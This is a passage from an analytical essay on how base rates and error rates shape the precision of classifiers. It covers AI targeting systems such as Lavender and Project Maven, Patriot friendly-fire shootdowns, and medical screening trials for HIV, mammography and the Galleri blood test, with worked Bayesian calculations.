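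Simpson blamed the training data. A program of this kind calculates its confidence from how well an image fits the patterns it has learned, and it may be unable to detect that the images now come from a different sensor at a different angle. An operator who saw only the confidence would have had no warning of the problem.

The case is weak evidence about weapons in service, because a general recalled it in a talk, the "maybe" is Simpson's own, and the article gives no number of trials. But other systems have also performed poorly in unfamiliar conditions. The first models of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone video, correctly detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) takes these figures from a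 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

Calibration alone does not make a system useful. In the invented district, where 10 of the 10,000 adults belong to the armed group, a program that gave every adult a 0.1 percent chance of membership would be perfectly calibrated but would identify none of the members. A program can also rank people well while overstating every probability. Engineers can correct the overstatement if they have enough cases with known answers from the place where the program will run, but armies tend to lack such cases.

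Testing Lavender's calibration would have required a separate sample at each level of the rating, but the staff reportedly drew one sample from the whole list. A list with an average precision of 90 percent might be 98 percent correct in the higher-rated half and 82 percent correct in the half nearer the threshold. An officer about to authorise a strike on someone in the lower half would be relying on a figure that is too high for that person.

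### How many trials a tiny error rate needs

When targets are rare, the tolerable false positive rate can be as low as 1 in 100,000, and no test of a few hundred cases can show that a system meets it. Suppose that the true rate is p and that testers run the system on n known non-targets. If the cases are independent, the chance that the system flags none of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The testers want to know how large p could be before such a clean result became implausible, with a chance below 5 percent. The answer is approximately:

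highest plausible false positive rate = 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean cases, testers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100. They need 3,000 clean cases for 1 in 1,000 and, as noted earlier, 300,000 for 1 in 100,000. A single false flag raises that last requirement to about 474,000.

The non-targets in a test must be separate cases. A drone camera recording 30 frames a second produces 300,000 frames in under three hours, but if they show the same few streets and parked cars, the test may contain only a few hundred independent objects. The non-targets must also resemble those the system will meet in use. In a test on a peaceful city, the measured false-positive rate would be too low, because such a city has few people like Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist whom the NSA's classifier ranked near the top. Such a test would,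 however, save a great deal of labelling, since every flag would be false by definition.

The Lavender check avoided this problem by sampling the flagged people instead. The army already knew the length of the list and the size of the population, so a few hundred cases were enough to estimate a false positive rate near 0.2 percent, if the labels were right. But by the same formula, if the staff had checked 300 people and found no errors, they could have concluded only that fewer than 1 in 100 people on the list had been wrongly flagged, which could still mean up to 370 people.

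### Strikes that nobody investigates

The strikes could supply much better evidence if someone established afterwards who had died. Abraham writes that in earlier wars Israeli intelligence did this after killing a commander, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Officers said that in Gaza the army dropped this check for junior targets to save time. The air force told the army whether the building had collapsed, but the army often did not know whether the target was dead.

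If an army counts every strike as correct until someone proves otherwise, then:

recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors that investigators find

If 100 of 1,000 strikes on individuals hit the wrong person and investigators find only five of these errors, the recorded precision is 99.5 percent, but the true precision is 90 percent. Dismissing the investigators would raise the recorded figure further without making the strikes more accurate. Looking only at strikes that drew complaints would understate precision, because complaints cluster around the worst cases. Properly investigating a random sample of strikes would avoid both biases.

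A 2019 strike in Syria shows how a mistake can go unrecorded. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that a survivor, Barakat, said the three men in the vehicle were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and Barakat lost an arm. The American military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, people then mistook it for a threat, but a record based on the military's finding would contain no error.

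*US Forces in Somalia*, a tally by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, put civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions at between 91 and 167, while American forces had confirmed five. The Intercept (2020) reported experts' concern that the military may count more dead civilians as combatants under relaxed targeting standards. When that happens, the label that made someone a target is also recorded as the outcome, and measured precision can approach 100 percent however poor the targeting is.

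Official investigations can still find large numbers of civilian deaths. In August 2026, a Pentagon report required by Congress acknowledged that two U.S. strikes in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But the capacity for such work has shrunk. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90 percent, and Central Command's casualty assessment team from ten people to one. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that U.S. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

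### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Because so little is known about individual strikes, researchers have to compare totals. Shabibi did this for Somalia in an analysis that The Intercept and Airwars published in November 2026. Maven reached an air base there in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, Airwars documented 64 alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven's arrival and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

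Most of the rise in deaths comes from the number of strikes, which grew 2.4-fold. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The change from one in seven to one in five could be due to chance alone, because it compares roughly nine strikes with a little over thirty.

The rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who then headed American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without any software. The earlier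 two-year period includes nine months under the looser rules, so comparing the two periods cannot separate the effect of these changes from Maven's.

Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven made targeting less accurate. If a system raised the share of strikes that hit the right person from 80 to 90 percent while the number of strikes grew from 64 to 153, strikes on the wrong person would still rise from about 13 to 15. Airwars also counts bystanders together with people whom the military mistook for fighters, and only the second group is relevant to precision.

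A fairer comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The military has the records for this, but the number of strikes the software aided remains classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the analysis on Airwars' site.

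## How the share of real targets changes with place and time

The invented district has ten members of the armed group among its 10,000 adults. The next district might have fifty, and the first might have none a month later if the group moves on. Software with the same error rates would be right about 31 percent of the people it flagged if there were fifty members, and wrong about all of them if there were none. A change in the share of real targets between testing and use, or during use, is called a base-rate shift.

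Air defence shows the effect more clearly than strikes on individuals do. When a battery shoots down an aircraft from its own side, the crew's colleagues know at once that the aircraft was not a real target, and an inquiry usually follows.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies each one, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, although crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had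 trained operators to trust the software. The board thought heavy missile attacks would require such a design.

Those attacks never came. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft), or about 4,600 for every missile. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an Army report that documented 23 Iraqi launches, but only nine of those missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. Even counting all 23, coalition aircraft flew about 1,800 sorties per missile.

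*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that American Patriot units engaged eleven targets. Nine were ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado, which the system classified as an anti-radiation missile, and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, which it classified as a ballistic missile. Crews shot both down, killing three airmen. Nine correct engagements out of eleven is a precision of 82 percent.

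The same two errors were a tiny fraction of the opportunities for error. About 60 Patriot fire units were monitoring the sky, and the Defense Science Board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, only one in a million led to a wrong engagement. But there were only nine real missiles, so the two errors were a large share of all engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas, with the same air traffic and the same two errors, about 0.2 percent of engagements would have been wrong.

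In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, an officer named Green, who had led a Patriot task force in Israel during the war, defended the system by citing more than 15,800 flights by mid-April and a success rate of about 99.8 percent. Two losses in 15,800 flights would be a success rate of 99.99 percent. Even the corrected figure is a poor defence, because a battery that never fired would score 100 percent.

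Neither rate is precise. With only eleven engagements, the true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 52 percent. The millions of observations were not independent, since a jet with a broken transponder looks equally suspicious on every sweep of the radar. The two shootdowns may understate how often crews came close to firing. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* describes pilots who found a Patriot radar locked on to them, took evasive action and called frantically for someone to break the lock. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy one.

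Deploying more Patriot batteries also added to the risk, because each one gave crews more chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile while the number of Iraqi missiles stayed the same. MIT Technology Review took the board's findings to mean that flawed intelligence had led the Army to deploy too many Patriots.

### What else went wrong, and what the Army changed

The ratio of aircraft to missiles explains why a few mistakes could make up so much of Patriot's record, but not why these two happened. The board blamed the identification system first. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded friend-or-foe query, and this system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The British ultimately blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder, according to Trench Art. That is compatible with Hawley's account, since a working transponder might have shown that the label was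 wrong.

A reply is strong evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Suppose one friendly flight in a hundred failed to answer. Over 41,000 sorties, 410 friendly flights would be silent, compared with nine missiles, so a contact judged on silence alone would be a missile only about 2 percent of the time.

Theodore Postol, a physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane, because Iraq's air force was not flying. This was a sound use of the base rate, but a rule against shooting at aircraft would not have protected either jet, because the software had labelled both as missiles.

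The board also found that a battery could be "very much alone", because it lacked the links needed to share and match radar tracks with other air defence systems. A crew that doubted a label had few ways to check it and very little time to do so, less than ten seconds in the Tornado case.

Operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot's software misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that developers had not fully fixed the problem and that operators' training did not cover it. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot had also targeted friendly aircraft in exercises in 2000 and 2002. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged crews to react quickly without questioning the system. Hawley calls the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine, but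 puts much of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

The board recommended repairing the identification system, improving the links between air defence systems and giving operators more control over firing. It also proposed safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. A corridor uses the base rate, because an object on an agreed route at an agreed time is much more likely to be a returning jet than a missile. An enemy who learned the route could exploit it, however.

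The Army rewrote the software and tried a new coordination centre in the battalion command post, but Hawley reports that shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in the next test. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, testers found again in a later trial that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. By then, many of the test unit's experienced operators had left for units about to deploy.

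### Aircraft shot down by mistake since 2020

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared for retaliation. Hours later, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after takeoff from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation authority concluded that the crew had moved the unit without realigning its radar, so the airliner appeared to come from a different direction, and that the operator fired without approval. Canada and Ukraine rejected the report as inadequate. If the report is right about the radar, the crew compounded that error by expecting an attack while airliners were still taking off from Tehran.

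The American cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at its strike group. The ship shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman and fired at a second, missing it by one or two aircraft lengths. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), people aboard the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

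That belief amounts to setting the base rate of friendly aircraft to zero. Suppose one missile and three jets are in the air, and a missile is 20 times as likely as a jet to produce a given radar track. The odds that the track is a missile are 20 to 3, or 87 percent, so there is still a strong reason to check again. A crew that is certain the jets have landed will be certain that the same track is a missile. No further radar evidence can change its mind, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero.

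The equipment that could have corrected the crew's belief was also failing. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been out for about three hours that evening, and the friend-or-foe system had failed repeatedly. TWZ reports that those on watch did not know it was down. The cruiser had operated with its strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Investigators still held the captain responsible, because the information available to the ship as a whole did not justify firing. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting software faults in the ships' combat system and begun 15 training initiatives.

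The war with Iran has led to more such losses. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. TWZ relays an unconfirmed report that a Kuwaiti fighter, not a ground battery, was responsible. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed four F-15Es destroyed in the war by early October, three of them in this incident.

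On 4 December 2026, an American fighter shot down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot survived. Gordon (2026), in *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*, reports that the attacker was probably another F-16 and that both aircraft were defending ships and American forces against missiles and drones. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting", the term the Pentagon now uses instead of "friendly fire". The full investigation is still under way.

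These cases cannot give an error rate because they do not include a count of the friendly aircraft that crews identified correctly. They also involve different weapons, and the role of software in the two 2026 incidents is unclear. But in each case, people were expecting or facing an attack while aircraft that were not targets were flying nearby. The share of hostile objects can rise within minutes when an attack starts and fall just as quickly when it ends, so crews who still expect missiles after the last one has passed are using an outdated base rate.

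### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

If a classifier states a probability, engineers can adjust it for a new base rate without retraining the classifier. Each base rate first has to be converted to odds, so that 10 percent becomes 1 to 9. The correction is:

corrected odds = stated odds × (base-rate odds in use ÷ base-rate odds in testing)

This follows from Bayes' rule. Dividing the stated odds by the base-rate odds in testing leaves the likelihood ratio of the evidence, and multiplying by the base-rate odds in use gives the odds for the new setting. With p as the stated probability, b as the base rate in testing and c as the base rate in use, the same correction in probabilities is:

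corrected probability = (p × c ÷ b) ÷ [(p × c ÷ b) + ((1 − p) × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − b))]

Suppose a system assigns someone a 90 percent probability of being a target, and it is calibrated for a place where one person in ten is a target. The corrected probability is 45 percent in a place where one person in a hundred is a target, and 7.5 percent where one in a thousand is.

The correction can be even larger for a classifier trained on equal numbers of targets and non-targets, a common way to give it enough examples of a rare class. If the model that scored the delivery driver at 0.91 was trained this way, and 0.91 was a calibrated probability for that even mix, the score corresponds to odds of 91 to 9. In the district, the odds that a person is a member are 1 to 999 rather than 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 91 to 8,991, a probability of about 1 percent. This is well below the 8.3 percent for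 the whole list because the driver scored barely above the threshold of 0.90.

The formula assumes that the stated probability was calibrated in testing and that only the mix of targets and non-targets has changed, so each group still looks the same to the system. The second assumption often fails in war. Fighters change their habits once they learn what gives them away, and civilians who flee or share phones may start to resemble fighters. In the U.S. Air Force's experiment with a new sensor angle, the images themselves had changed, so adjusting for the number of missiles would not have corrected the program's confidence.

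The correction also requires the new base rate, which armies rarely know. In principle they can estimate it from the share of people the system flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The system in the invented district flags 1.09 percent of adults. Given a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1.0 percent, this yields the correct base rate of 0.1 percent. If testers had measured the false positive rate as 0.9 percent, the estimate would be 0.21 percent, twice the true value. If they had measured 1.1 percent, it would be below zero. When targets are this rare, false alarms make up nearly all the flags, so a small error in measuring the false positive rate causes a large error in the estimate.

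### When a search uses up its targets

A successful campaign can lower the base rate. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 people in a city are targets, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. It flags 800 targets and 495 non-targets, so its precision is 62 percent. Suppose the army then kills or detains everyone on the list and searches again among those who remain.

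| Pass | Targets at the start | Targets flagged | Non-targets flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 800 | 495 | 62% |
| Second | 200 | 160 | about 493 | 25% |
| Third | 40 | 32 | about 490 | 6% |

The classifier performs equally well on each pass, but the first pass removes four fifths of the targets and only one non-target in 200. The base rate therefore drops from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The first list contains about 0.6 non-targets for every target, the second about three and the third about fifteen.

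The table assumes that each pass uses fresh data and that a person's results are independent from one pass to the next. If the army ran the same software on the same records, it would flag nobody new, since everyone left had already scored below the threshold. To flag more people, it would have to lower the threshold, which also reduces precision. In practice, some of the remaining targets would have data that never look suspicious, so the second pass would probably find fewer than 160. But an armed group that recruits to replace its losses keeps the base rate up.

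A precision measured early in a campaign, like the one reported for Lavender, can therefore become outdated even if the software and the threshold stay the same. Commanders make the problem worse if they keep asking for as many new targets as before, because with fewer real targets left, they can fill the quota only by including more people who are not targets.

### Narrowing the search

An army can also raise the base rate deliberately by searching only where other intelligence indicates the targets are. Suppose an informant says that 600 of the city's 1,000 targets live in one neighbourhood of 10,000 people. If the informant is right, the base rate there is 6 percent instead of 1 percent, and the same classifier's precision rises to 91 percent. The table compares this case with two ways narrowing the search can fail.

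| Search | Targets flagged | Non-targets flagged | Precision | Share of people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 800 | 495 | 62% | 1.3% |
| Neighbourhood, informant right (600 targets) | 480 | 47 | 91% | 5.3% |
| Neighbourhood, informant wrong (20 targets) | 16 | 50 | 24% | 0.7% |
| Informant right, but civilians resemble targets (false positive rate 5%) | 480 | 470 | 51% | 9.5% |

Even a successfully narrowed search misses the 400 targets who live elsewhere, so it finds only 48 percent of all targets in the city instead of 80 percent. In air defence, the harm from failing to intercept a missile could rule out narrowing the search. In a search for individuals, the army may be able to look for the others later.

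If the informant is wrong, narrowing the search to the neighbourhood is worse than searching the whole city. The neighbourhood then has a lower base rate than the city, but analysts who trust the informant will think it has a higher one and believe flags they should doubt. Those aboard the Gettysburg made this kind of mistake when they believed that every friendly jet had landed.

Resemblance between fighters and their neighbours is harder to detect. People who live near fighters may be their relatives, drive the same roads and call the same shops, so testers who measured a false positive rate of 0.5 percent across the city cannot assume that it holds in this neighbourhood. The danger is greatest when analysts narrow the search using information that the classifier also uses. If they select everyone whose phone has been near a known member's phone, they will include non-members such as a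 delivery driver. A classifier that uses the same contact as evidence will then raise the score of everyone in the group, although the contact no longer separates members from non-members. An analyst who treats the narrowing and the score as independent evidence will count the contact twice.

The share of people flagged is a partial check on the informant's claim. If the informant is right, the system should flag about 5 percent of the neighbourhood, so a result of 0.7 percent would be a clear warning that the targets are not there. A high share would not prove the informant right, because civilians who resemble targets also raise it. To find out how many of the flagged people are targets, analysts would have to investigate a random sample of them using evidence that came from neither the informant nor the classifier.

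## What medical screening shows about rare conditions

For decades, doctors have screened large numbers of apparently healthy people for diseases that few of them have, and followed up those who were flagged. Medical records later show who was ill, so researchers can count the errors and see which safeguards keep a wrong flag from doing serious harm.

### HIV and the third test

The World Health Organization (WHO) wants at least 99 percent of HIV diagnoses to be correct, a measure called precision. WHO (2019) therefore encouraged countries to require three consecutive reactive (positive) tests for a diagnosis when fewer than 5 percent of test results are positive. Above that level, two reactive tests are enough.

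In its calculation, WHO assumes that each test has a specificity of at least 98 percent, which means that it gives a false positive for at most 2 percent of uninfected people. If every infected person also reacts to every test, and an error on one test doesn't make an error on the next more likely, each reactive result multiplies the odds of infection by at least 100 ÷ 2, or 50. Two reactive results multiply the odds by at least 2,500, and three by at least 125,000.

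| Share of tested people who are infected | Precision after one reactive test | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 99.2% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 34% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 92.6% | 99.8% |

Two tests reach 99 percent precision only if at least 3.8 percent of the people tested are infected, so the 5 percent rule leaves a small margin. In a later information note, WHO (2023) repeats that the precision of two tests drops considerably when fewer than 5 percent of the people tested are infected.

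Malawi shows how success in diagnosing HIV brings a country below that line. The share of people with HIV who did not know they had it fell from about 78 percent in 2005 to 14 percent in 2017, which left fewer infections to find. WHO projected that by 2025 only 1.5 percent of test results would be positive, although 8.4 percent of adults would have HIV. Precision would then be below 97 percent with two tests and above 99.9 percent with three. Almost half of the positive results came from people who already knew their status and were testing again. Without them, new diagnoses would make up only 0.5 percent of results. At that rate, the table indicates that about 7 percent of new diagnoses would be wrong if two tests were enough for a diagnosis.

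The order of the tests matters as well as their number. A person whose first test is non-reactive gets a negative result. If the first two tests are reactive but the third is not, the result is inconclusive and the person returns in 14 days. If the first test is reactive and the second is not, staff repeat the first. The result is negative if the repeat is non-reactive; otherwise, the person returns in 14 days.

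Some programmes have instead used the third test as a tie-breaker, diagnosing HIV when the first and third tests were reactive and the second was not. Following the majority in this way removes most of the protection against false diagnoses. If 0.5 percent of the people tested are infected and each test catches 99 percent of infections, about eight uninfected people will show that pattern for every infected person who does.

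The third test is as valuable as the table suggests only if its errors are unrelated to those of the other two. WHO tells countries to use distinct products and to verify that they work well together. It also recommends retesting everyone before treatment starts, to catch human errors such as mislabelled results. The third test adds little cost because only people who have reacted twice need it. In Malawi, that meant about 120,000 third tests in 2019, compared with more than four million first tests, and added less than 2 percent to the cost.

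### Breast cancer and repeated false alarms

Mammography, an X-ray examination of the breast, produces many more false alarms than the HIV strategy. When radiologists see something suspicious, they recall the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue to be examined under a microscope. In *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography*, Lehman, Arao and colleagues (2017) found that American radiologists recalled 11.6 percent of the women they screened, and that only 4.4 percent of those recalled had cancer.

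Women have many mammograms, so false alarms accumulate. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, estimated that 56 percent of American women who had a standard digital mammogram every year for ten years would get at least one false recall. With newer three-dimensional images, the figure was 50 percent. If the ten rounds were independent, the American rate would give about 69 percent. The true figure is probably lower partly because the same women tend to have repeated false alarms. About 12 percent of women would get a mistaken recommendation for a biopsy over the ten years.

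Swedish radiologists recall only about one woman in fifty. Sweden's MASAI trial, which covered 105,934 women, compared the usual reading by two radiologists with reading supported by AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent.

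*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The medical reference service epocrates gives a specificity of 98.5 percent in both groups and a sensitivity of 73.8 percent without AI. AI-supported reading found 29 percent more cancers.

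| Per 1,000 women screened | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Healthy women recalled | about 15 | about 15 |
| Sensitivity | 74% | 80% |
| Precision of a recall | 25% | 30% |

AusDoc's headline of a 12 percent cut in interval cancers overstates the result. With about 53,000 women in each group, the difference is about 11 cancers, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. The trial was designed to show that AI support is no worse than two readers, and it did. The gain in precision came entirely from finding more cancers, because the number of healthy women recalled barely changed. If 15 in every 1,000 women screened are falsely recalled and the rounds are independent, a Swedish woman who attends 15 rounds has about a 20 percent chance of at least one false recall.

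### One blood test for many cancers

Galleri, a blood test made by the American company GRAIL, comes closer to the low false positive rates needed when targets are rare. It detects chemical patterns on fragments of tumour DNA and predicts which organ the DNA came from. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of PATHFINDER 2, a study of North Americans aged 50 or older with no suspicion of cancer. Among 32,007 people with a year of follow-up, the test flagged 287, of whom 173 had cancer, a precision of 60.3 percent. Specificity was 99.64 percent and sensitivity was 39.3 percent.

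A flag multiplied the odds of cancer by about 109. Precision reached 60 percent because about one participant in 73 was diagnosed with cancer within the year, almost 14 times the base rate in the invented district. A classifier with the same likelihood ratio would have a precision of about 10 percent in that district.

In the NHS-Galleri trial in England, 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 gave blood up to three times, about a year apart. Researchers tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of the participants and stored the rest. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for each round.

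| Round | People tested | Had a cancer diagnosis within 12 months | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70,325 | 1.60% | 37.2% | 0.44% | 58.0% |
| Second | 64,498 | 1.49% | 27.1% | 0.40% | 50.4% |
| Third | 62,323 | 1.54% | 26.7% | 0.50% | 45.8% |

Precision fell by 12 percentage points, mostly because sensitivity fell. The first round had removed many of the cancers that the test finds easily, and those that remained or newly appeared were harder to detect. The base rate, the share of people with cancer, hardly changed. If the test had kept its first-round likelihood ratio, precision in the third round would still have been 57 percent. A targeting campaign could run into the same problem even if the armed group replaced every member it lost, because the campaign would remove the easily recognised members first.

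The follow-up also showed that some apparent false positives were early detections. Of the 303 people counted as false positives in the first round, 54 were diagnosed with cancer during the next two rounds, 44 of them at a site the test had predicted. The general rate of about 1.5 percent a year would give only about nine diagnoses. Counting those 54 as correct would raise first-round precision from 58 to 66 percent, so the measured error rate depends on how long people are followed.

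The trial's main purpose was to find out whether testing reduces late-stage cancer, and over this period testing did not. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 types of cancer and reports that 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the other had cancers at stage III or IV, the two most advanced stages. Stage IV cancers were 14 percent less frequent with testing, but an increase in stage III cancers offset the decrease. The team suggests that testing caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have been found at stage IV. That would be a benefit, but the trial has not yet shown it.

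Specialists disagree about what this means. Nitzan Rosenfeld of the Barts Cancer Institute said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results* that an overall precision of 52 percent was high, given that only 6 percent of people urgently referred for suspected cancer in England have it. Responding to the same results, Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research said that nothing yet justified offering the test to the whole population, and that scans and biopsies for healthy people would take capacity from patients with symptoms. Both points are sound. At the trial's false positive rate of 0.45 percent, each round of testing a million people would send about 4,400 without cancer for investigation.

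In September 2026, an advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration voted on Galleri, a multi-cancer early detection test. According to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026), all ten members voted that the test is safe, but the vote that it is effective was only six to four. Seven thought that the benefits outweigh the risks, two disagreed and one abstained. The agency does not have to follow the panel's advice.

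### What stands between a flag and surgery

A positive blood test only starts an investigation. If surgeons operated on everyone the test flagged, a precision near 50 percent would be intolerable. Instead, doctors usually start by scanning the organ the test predicted. If they see something suspicious, they take a biopsy, and a pathologist looks for cancer cells.

A scan on its own may be a fairly weak check. The review *Liquid biopsy, multi-cancer early detection, and artificial intelligence* describes DETECT-A, a study of an earlier blood test in 10,006 women. Adding a whole-body scan raised precision from 19.4 to 40.6 percent, so the scan multiplied the odds of cancer by less than three. A biopsy is much stronger evidence because it examines the suspected disease directly.

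In PATHFINDER 2, doctors investigated 290 people after a positive result, and 213 of them had at least one invasive procedure. About 90 percent of those procedures were non-surgical. Before any whole-body scan, 89 percent of the people with cancer had an invasive procedure, compared with 46 percent of the people without it, so the earlier checks spared about half of the wrongly flagged people an invasive procedure. Only four people with a false positive had surgery, which Nabavizadeh and colleagues write was necessary to rule out cancer. All four had benign growths.

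These checks took a median of 37 days for people who had cancer and 70 days for people who did not. Ruling out cancer takes longer than confirming it because doctors who find nothing at the predicted site have to look elsewhere.

### Overdiagnosis

Screening detects some cancers that would never cause symptoms, either because the tumour grows too slowly or because the patient would die of something else first. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. A biopsy cannot prevent it, because the patient has cancer and the biopsy confirms that the flag is a true positive. The patient then undergoes surgery or other treatment without any benefit.

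South Korea is an extreme case. Doctors there began offering cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid, a gland in the neck, and by 2011 the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses was 15 times what it had been in 1993 (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014, *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"*). Deaths from the disease stayed about the same. Most of the patients had all or part of their thyroid removed, and many will need replacement hormones for life.

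In *The Benefits and Harms of Breast Cancer Screening*, the Independent UK Panel on Breast Cancer Screening (2012) estimated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50 would prevent about 43 deaths from breast cancer and overdiagnose about 129 women. The panel stressed that these estimates were uncertain because they came from old trials, but still judged the programme worthwhile. Nobody can tell which women were overdiagnosed, because a woman whose harmless tumour has been removed looks just like one whom surgery has saved.

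Researchers can detect overdiagnosis only by comparing groups. In NHS-Galleri, 3,637 people in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group were diagnosed with cancer. Sasieni and colleagues think the extra early-stage cancers are probably serious disease found sooner, because in earlier studies people with positive results survived about as long as cancer patients in general. But they acknowledge that the extra cancers may be slower-growing and that their data cannot yet rule out overdiagnosis. In MASAI, screening with AI support found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screening rounds would have caught some of the other 65, and some might never have caused harm. The standard measure of sensitivity counts them all as successes, so finding more harmless tumours can raise a screening method's score.

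### When a screening programme should exist at all

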